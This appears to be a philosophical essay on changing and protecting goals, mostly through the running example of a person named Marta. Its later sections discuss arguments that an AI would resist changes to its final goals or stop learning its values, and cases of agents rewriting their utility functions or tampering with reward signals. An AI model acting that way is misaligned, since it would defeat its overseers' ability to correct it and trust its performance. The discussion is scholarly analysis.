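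Past goals raise a separate difficulty. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Most people would say that her old wish no longer counts because she has lost it. By the same reasoning, her present wishes will eventually stop counting too, which makes it harder to see why she should now put them ahead of what she will want later.

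The formula shows Marta exactly what she has to decide, but she still has to rely on her present judgement to choose any rule. A future self might have chosen different weights, and combining the selves' opinions about weights would require another set of weights.

### Comparing the utilities of different selves

The table assumed that a point means the same to each self. But utilities represent preferences, and halving all of a person's utilities leaves those preferences unchanged. If Marta halved the mother's scores, the 12 would become 6. With present and future weighted equally, the child would then score 5 against 6.5 for childlessness, so the verdict would change even though the preferences of each self stayed the same.

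Pettigrew examines several ways to find a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone could compare two people by imagining being each of them. To use his method, Marta would have to accurately imagine being a mother, which Paul says she can't do.

Another method sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Suppose a man's utilities run from −10 to 10, with ice cream at 2. On the new scale, ice cream is worth 12/20 = 0.6. If he then imagines an outcome worth −30, the value of ice cream rises to 32/40 = 0.8, though he likes it no more than before.

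It seems more promising to look for something whose value has stayed the same, but this may give us only an unchanged gap between two values. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri joins the police and comes to value conformity more, but says she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as she always did. He points out that the value of an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream includes the value of the rest of her life, which she now sees differently, so at most the gap between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. An unchanged gap would fix the size of a point for both selves but not where zero lies. The zero matters for Marta because the mother she would become exists only if she has the child. Adding 3 to all the mother's scores would therefore raise the total for having the child and leave the total for childlessness unchanged.

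According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew's eventual solution puts the utility functions of a person's different selves on a common scale by matching intervals, and whether any such comparison succeeds is still an open question. Paul objects that studies of how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggest these comparisons are hard to make. She also thinks Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people.

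A limited agent is also unlikely to be able to describe outcomes in as much detail as Pettigrew's rule requires. He shows that the rule can give different results depending on how finely the agent describes the outcomes, so he proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about. Marta would have to list now what she would care about as a mother, including things she has never thought of.

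### Acting for a value one only half grasps

Pettigrew's rule starts from selves whose values are already settled. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard examines how a person moves from one set of values to another. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs appreciate. She suspects there is something to appreciate, and she drinks, reads and takes advice to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard calls the learner's reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and aim at a good of which the learner has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp".

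If Marta loves the sound of a cello but can't follow a whole sonata, she might take lessons partly to hear what her teacher hears. Her aim differs from a maieutic end, such as wanting some career or other, because she is already aiming at a particular value. It also differs from Paul's curiosity, because she expects to find something good, and she can aspire to music without caring what she would discover by emigrating.

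An instrumentalist about rationality could say that Marta is only training herself. She wants to become someone who enjoys sonatas, so she practises until she does. Nothing she believed beforehand showed that sonatas were worth hearing, and by the time she can judge, the training has shaped her judgement.

To test whether someone learning to appreciate cello music wants only enjoyment, we can imagine a pill that would make her enjoy every piece equally. If she wanted only enjoyment, the pill would provide it with less work. But if she wanted to hear what was good in the music, she would have reason to refuse the pill, because she would no longer be able to tell a fine performance from a clumsy one. An aspirant like her also treats some of her own reactions as mistakes. She may notice that she likes only the loud passages, suspect that she is missing something, and listen again. This looks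 like reasoning about an end, even though much of it is practice.

A person can have a dim sense of a great value, trust her teachers and correct her reactions by their standards without the end being a good one. A recruit to a cult may do all three. Marta, who is learning the cello, can protect herself to some extent by talking to people who gave it up as well as those who stayed, and by checking after a year whether she can still criticise her teacher.

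Callard thinks that becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because the decision is often part of a process of thinking and learning that takes years. Paul could reply that none of this preparation reveals what having a child is like. Callard can accept that, since an aspirant needs only a partial grasp. But a parent can't stop the way a learner who turns out to dislike wine can, so a partial grasp that justifies a term of lessons may not justify having a child.

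### What better information would change

Paul says the obstacle she describes is a practical limit on what people can know, and that someone could in principle find out the missing values. An agent with unlimited information would know how it would feel as a parent, which class it would end up in, and how its preferences would change. It could fill in every number in Marta's table, at least on each self's own scale.

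Such an agent could still face the problem of the man who feared becoming boring. He foresaw the change correctly, but he needed to know whether to judge it by the preferences he had or the ones he would acquire. Cheragh also knows exactly what will happen. Neither of them could work out how much weight their future attitudes deserve by learning more facts about those attitudes.

Things would be different if there were a correct answer about how valuable parenthood or a good novel is, regardless of what anyone thinks. An agent with unlimited knowledge would know that answer, and any change in its values would only move them closer to the truth or further from it. Pettigrew rejects this solution because he thinks it relies on an implausibly strong view of value. Even if he is wrong, Marta would have to find out the correct answer before she could use it.

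Having a child might also change an agent's values less if the agent already knew everything. Parents may come to care about different things partly because they learn what it is like to love a child, and an agent that already knew this would already have changed. The hormonal changes that Paul mentions in both mothers and fathers would still occur. But if learning what parenthood is like can itself change what a person cares about, then choosing to learn it would be transformative too, and Marta would have to make that choice with her current values.

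## When to keep a goal and when to reopen it

Suppose Marta waits another year to decide whether to have a child and spends the autumn on running and Portuguese. In October a friend invites her to join a choir that meets on the night of her Portuguese class, and in December her knee starts to hurt. Either could be a reason to reconsider her list of goals. Reconsidering it whenever something happened would leave her little time for the goals themselves, but if she never reconsidered it, she might run on a damaged knee until spring.

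In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans spare limited agents from constantly rethinking what to do. He then worked with the artificial intelligence researchers Israel and Pollack to turn the idea into a design for an artificial agent. They explain in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best action afresh at every moment. But the longer a real agent thinks, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its reasoning.

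A plan reduces the thinking an agent has to do. Someone who has planned to attend a meeting no longer weighs everything she might do that afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of her day on the assumption that she will go. The plan can do this only if it is stable, so that she doesn't readily reopen it. It should also be partial, because details about the distant future are often not worth settling. People often decide on an end and leave the means for later. For example, someone might decide to buy a book but not how to pay for it. If she also plans to spend all her cash at lunch, the two plans are consistent as long as she hasn't decided to pay for the book in cash.

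### Letting some options back in

In the 1988 design, the agent looks for ways to carry out its plans and for unexpected opportunities and threats. A "compatibility filter" removes any option that conflicts with an existing plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation, or it would save no time, so it will sometimes make mistakes. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time, in which case it would remove the choir from Marta's options.

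A second mechanism, the filter override, lets an incompatible option through if it meets certain conditions. The agent then weighs the option against the part of the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani, 2024) distinguishes reconsidering an intention, or reopening the decision, from revising it, or changing the plans.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan because of an incompatible option, and bold when it does not. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that arrives to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer display.

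| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Yes, and she turns it up | Yes, it saves a new tube |
| She could repair the old tube | Yes, and she repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the comparison takes too long |
| She could repair the old tube, but it would soon fail again | Yes, and she replaces it as planned | No, she would have done the same without thinking |
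| A spare tube, worse than the one she brought | No | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Yes, she has more important work to do |

In the last case Rosie uses the worse tube, but she isn't at fault, because comparing the tubes would have taken more effort than the better one was worth. No design could make her reconsider only when it would help, because an agent that always knew when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change could make that change without deliberating. If Rosie's designer makes her less cautious, she will waste less time but miss more opportunities. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed chances.

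Marta could decide in September that pain lasting more than a week would reopen her running goal, but that a single invitation would not reopen her Portuguese goal. She should choose these conditions carefully, because they can screen out a good option without her noticing. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe a politician, Phil, who can keep his seat in the House of Representatives, stand for the Senate or retire. He values keeping his seat at 200, winning a Senate seat at 300 and losing that race at 100, so he should stand for the Senate if his chance of winning is above one half. But he has never seriously considered retiring, so he gives it no value, and no change in his chances could lead him to choose it.

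### Bold and cautious agents in a changing world

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had devised for testing artificial agents. Holes worth different numbers of points appear on the grid and later vanish, and the agent scores a hole's points by reaching it before it vanishes. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of the holes that appeared.

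Their bold agent finished each plan before making another, their cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Boldness worked better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agent wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed very fast, caution worked better, because the bold agent kept heading for holes that had vanished and missed better ones. Slower planning also favoured boldness, because each reconsideration took longer.

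Marta faces a similar trade-off if she gives the novel a ten-week trial at ten hours a week. Suppose there is a chance d that the draft will be beyond repair by the end of the fifth week, and that she would notice only by stopping to reread it. An hour's review each week would then save her 50 hours of pointless work and take 5 hours. If the draft stays sound, the reviews will take 10 hours and save nothing. They are worthwhile when

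45d > 10(1 − d),

which means when d is above about 18 per cent. If each review took two hours, d would have to be above 33 per cent.

The Tileworld agent never has to ask whether filling holes is worthwhile, because every hole has a point value. The simulations therefore help Marta decide how often to review her goals, but not what standard to use when she does.

### What should trigger a review

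Cariani objects to reviewing plans only at fixed intervals, because the need for review depends on how the agent or its surroundings have changed. In Tileworld, Pollack and Ringuette's agent reopened its plan when a new hole was worth enough extra points, but few agents elsewhere can compare options so easily. Under a more general rule, the agent would compare how desirable its current plan and the new option are overall. Cariani points out that this comparison is most of what deliberation involves, so the agent would have to deliberate to find out whether to deliberate.

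His solution is to compare options on single features that bear on their desirability and that the agent can know at little or no cost. If d is such a feature and τ is the threshold for it, the agent reconsiders when

d(new option) − d(current plan) > τ

for at least one feature. Each feature has its own threshold, and the agent compares the new option only with its current answer to the same question. The choir would compete with Portuguese over what to do on Tuesday evenings, but not with Marta's plans for breakfast.

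This rule is quick, but it can miss good options. Marta scored Portuguese at 5 for achievement and 5 for company. Suppose her threshold is 3 for both, the choir scores 1 and 9, and a Tuesday book group scores 7 and 7. She reopens her plan for the choir because it is 4 points better for company. She does not reopen it for the book group, which is only 2 points better on each feature, even though its total is 14 and the other two total 10 each. Marta could catch some of these options by also reopening her plan for any option that is better in every way she can easily check.

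### The case for protecting final goals

So far, Marta has reopened her plans while keeping the standards by which she judges them. Steve Omohundro, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in later work, argued that a sufficiently intelligent artificial agent would tend to protect its final goals from change. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent judges its options by the goals it has now.
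2. If it gave up a final goal, its later self would do less to achieve that goal.
3. So, judged by its present goals, giving up a final goal usually has worse results than keeping it.
4. So a rational agent will usually keep its final goals.

Bostrom counts keeping one's goals among the "convergent" instrumental values, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. *Instrumental succession* explains that a "drive" in Omohundro's sense is only a tendency and need not involve feeling. Bostrom's argument is about what would help achieve a goal, so, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he needs an account of what it means to promote one. On one possible account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, as keeping the goal usually does.

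The argument seems convincing for some human goals. Suppose a hypnotist offers to replace Marta's wish to write with a love of television. She would be perfectly satisfied afterwards, but she now wants to write a novel, and her later satisfaction counts for nothing towards that goal. The example also shows that the first premise is a strong assumption. In Pettigrew's terms, it gives all the weight to the present self, so anyone who thinks future selves deserve some weight can reject the conclusion.

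### A formal version

Hibbard proved an early version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger result and identified kinds of agent for which the argument fails.

In this model, each action affects the world and can also replace the agent's policy or utility function. The utility function scores every step from 0 to 1, and each score counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

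One of their examples is an agent rewarded for winning at chess. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose it would earn a total of 6 by keeping its goal, but would play carelessly after the change and earn only 1 by the original measure. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates its future.

| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
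|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | whichever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal, assuming its play won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it could damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by that function in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, whereas this result covers all optimal policies.

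Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well on its original goal, since they defined the agent as maximising that goal. Their more useful finding is that, to protect its goals, the agent has to choose optimally from the start and know what every modification would do. The proof also assumes that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on the modifications. Even then, it might tamper with the chess program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won.

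Marta doesn't choose optimally, and she can't predict how a year of coaching would change her. If she gradually becomes devoted to the team, she may never face a choice between keeping her old goals and changing them. So the theorem doesn't imply that she will keep her goals. But if she judges the future by her present goals, she has a reason to watch for changes that would defeat them.

### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

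Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument on different grounds. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that instrumental rationality does not forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because the agent need not be irrational at any point. Before the change, it may be doing everything its goal requires at that time. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it doesn't have to take any means to it. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a short defence of their argument, grants that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and denies only that abandoning it is irrational.

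*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She hasn't failed at any goal she had on Tuesday. An online discussion of the paper includes a harder case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. A critic argues that deciding not to press it would be irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is a necessary means to that. The authors reply that a future failure doesn't matter instrumentally if she will no longer have the goal when it happens.

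The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. People often take steps today because they expect their motivation to fail, as when they pay for a class in advance. Ronya's case is different if she wants cake only as long as she likes it. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence. Marta's running goal may be like this, since she might see no loss in giving it up if she stopped enjoying it. But if she wants to finish the novel because she thinks it worth writing, losing interest would be an obstacle she should plan for.

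The dispute also depends on how an agent can comply with the requirement to take the means to their ends. Some philosophers think an agent can always comply by dropping the end. If they are right, Marian isn't at fault for abandoning her goal. An instrumentalist who wants to criticise her needs a stronger requirement, under which she must also give weight now to what she currently wants for tomorrow.

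### Whether understanding a goal can change it

Wolfhart Totschnig, in "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), argued that an agent with a general understanding of the world may come to change its final goal as that understanding develops. Since a general understanding would include the agent itself and what it is trying to do, he questioned the assumption, behind the argument for protecting goals, that a final goal is fixed and intelligence merely serves it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in 2022, arguing that a generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals, and that the claim that any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence applies only to a narrower, instrumental kind of intelligence.

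One reply is that an agent can understand a goal completely and still keep it. A mother may learn that evolution gave her ancestors a tendency to love their children, and still love her own just as much. The Count of Monte Cristo could write an excellent study of revenge without giving up his own. To show that understanding would change a goal, Totschnig, Müller and Cannon need to explain why the agent's new knowledge would count against the goal.

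This is easier to explain for an agent like Marta, who has many goals, some of them vague, that partly depend on one another. If she understands why she wants to write a novel, she may find that she wanted her father's approval and could talk to him instead. An agent with one precise goal and no other concerns would have nothing for such a discovery to conflict with. Someone who thinks reason reveals which goals are worthwhile could say that even this agent would see its mistake. An instrumentalist would deny it, and the general ability to think about goals doesn't settle which view is right.

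How an agent represents its goals also matters. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* points out that in some branches of artificial intelligence, a goal is a state the agent either achieves or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips, rather than a quantity to maximise. Such agents may have no single final goal, and researchers have studied how they could choose which goals to pursue. But there is no widely accepted method for adding new goals, so these agents don't meet Totschnig's standard for full autonomy either.

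### When the agent is unsure, or short of time

Marta often doesn't know what matters most to her, which can give her a reason to let her goals change. Suppose she thinks music and languages are equally likely to turn out to matter more. The right choice is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 2. If she commits now, she can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. If trying both for a month would reveal the answer but lower her total by 1 point, she can expect 10 − 1 = 9, so she should keep the question open.

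If Marta already had the fixed goal of learning the cello, the same month would look dangerous, because it might leave her wanting to learn Portuguese instead. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem for artificial agents that learn their values. If learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. An agent with a fixed aim of finding out what matters has no such reason to stop, since each discovery serves that aim. Marta's attitude to the month therefore depends on whether she expects to learn what she cared about all along or to acquire a new preference. She may not be able to tell which, especially if her present wishes are vague.

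Lack of time can also give an agent a reason to lose a goal. The second premise is about what happens to one goal when the agent gives it up, but a limited agent has other goals that need the same hours. On Marta's earlier estimates, running and Portuguese are together worth 61 points, and adding the novel reduces the total to 50. If she can't keep away from her manuscript while she still wants to write, losing that desire would serve her present goals better. An agent with perfect self-control could value the novel just as highly without spending time on it. The evidence on giving up goals suggests a small benefit at most, and it doesn't show how often people are in Marta's position.

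Another exception is a trader known to care only about money, who would make more money if he also valued keeping his word. In both cases the agent can follow the first premise and still have a reason to change its goals. The argument works best for a single goal that doesn't interfere with the agent's other goals or deter people whose help the agent needs.

### When the world turns out to be different

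Even an agent determined to keep its goals may find that it no longer knows what keeping them involves. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's picture of what the world contains. His example, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything in that ontology.

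A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers usually want to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that change. The agent might manipulate the signal instead of making the change.

He proposes translating the old goal into the new picture. Suppose the old model has states r with utilities U(r). For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state. The utility of s is then

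U′(s) = Σ φ(r given s)·U(r),

where the sum covers all the old states. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction. He chooses the two maps so that each model, with translation, predicts as accurately as possible what the other predicts about the agent's actions and observations.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. The best translation from ten runs of his program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end. The centre of the new corridor corresponded about equally to the two middle positions of the old one. If the agent had valued those two at 0.4 and 0.6, the centre would be worth about 0.5.

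De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also preserves the role a state plays in the agent's predictions, which may not be what made the state worth wanting.

People can face the same problem. Suppose a monk has devoted his life to saving souls and comes to believe souls don't exist. He could continue by comforting the dying or helping people become kinder, or he could decide that nothing is left of his goal. Specification makes a vague goal more definite while its terms still apply, but the monk has to decide what, if anything, "souls" referred to. He can't protect his goal just by refusing to change it, because a successor who comforts the dying and one who teaches kindness could each claim to have kept it, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

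The argument for protecting goals assumes that an agent can tell whether its successor shares them, and the monk can't. An agent whose first picture of the world was complete and correct would never need to translate its goal into a new picture. De Blanc suggests that a designer could give an artificial agent many possible pictures and translate its goal into all of them before turning it on. A person can't prepare for every discovery, so the monk has to work from particular cases. He could recall visits that seemed worthwhile when he made them, and ask which would still seem worthwhile if no soul had been at stake.
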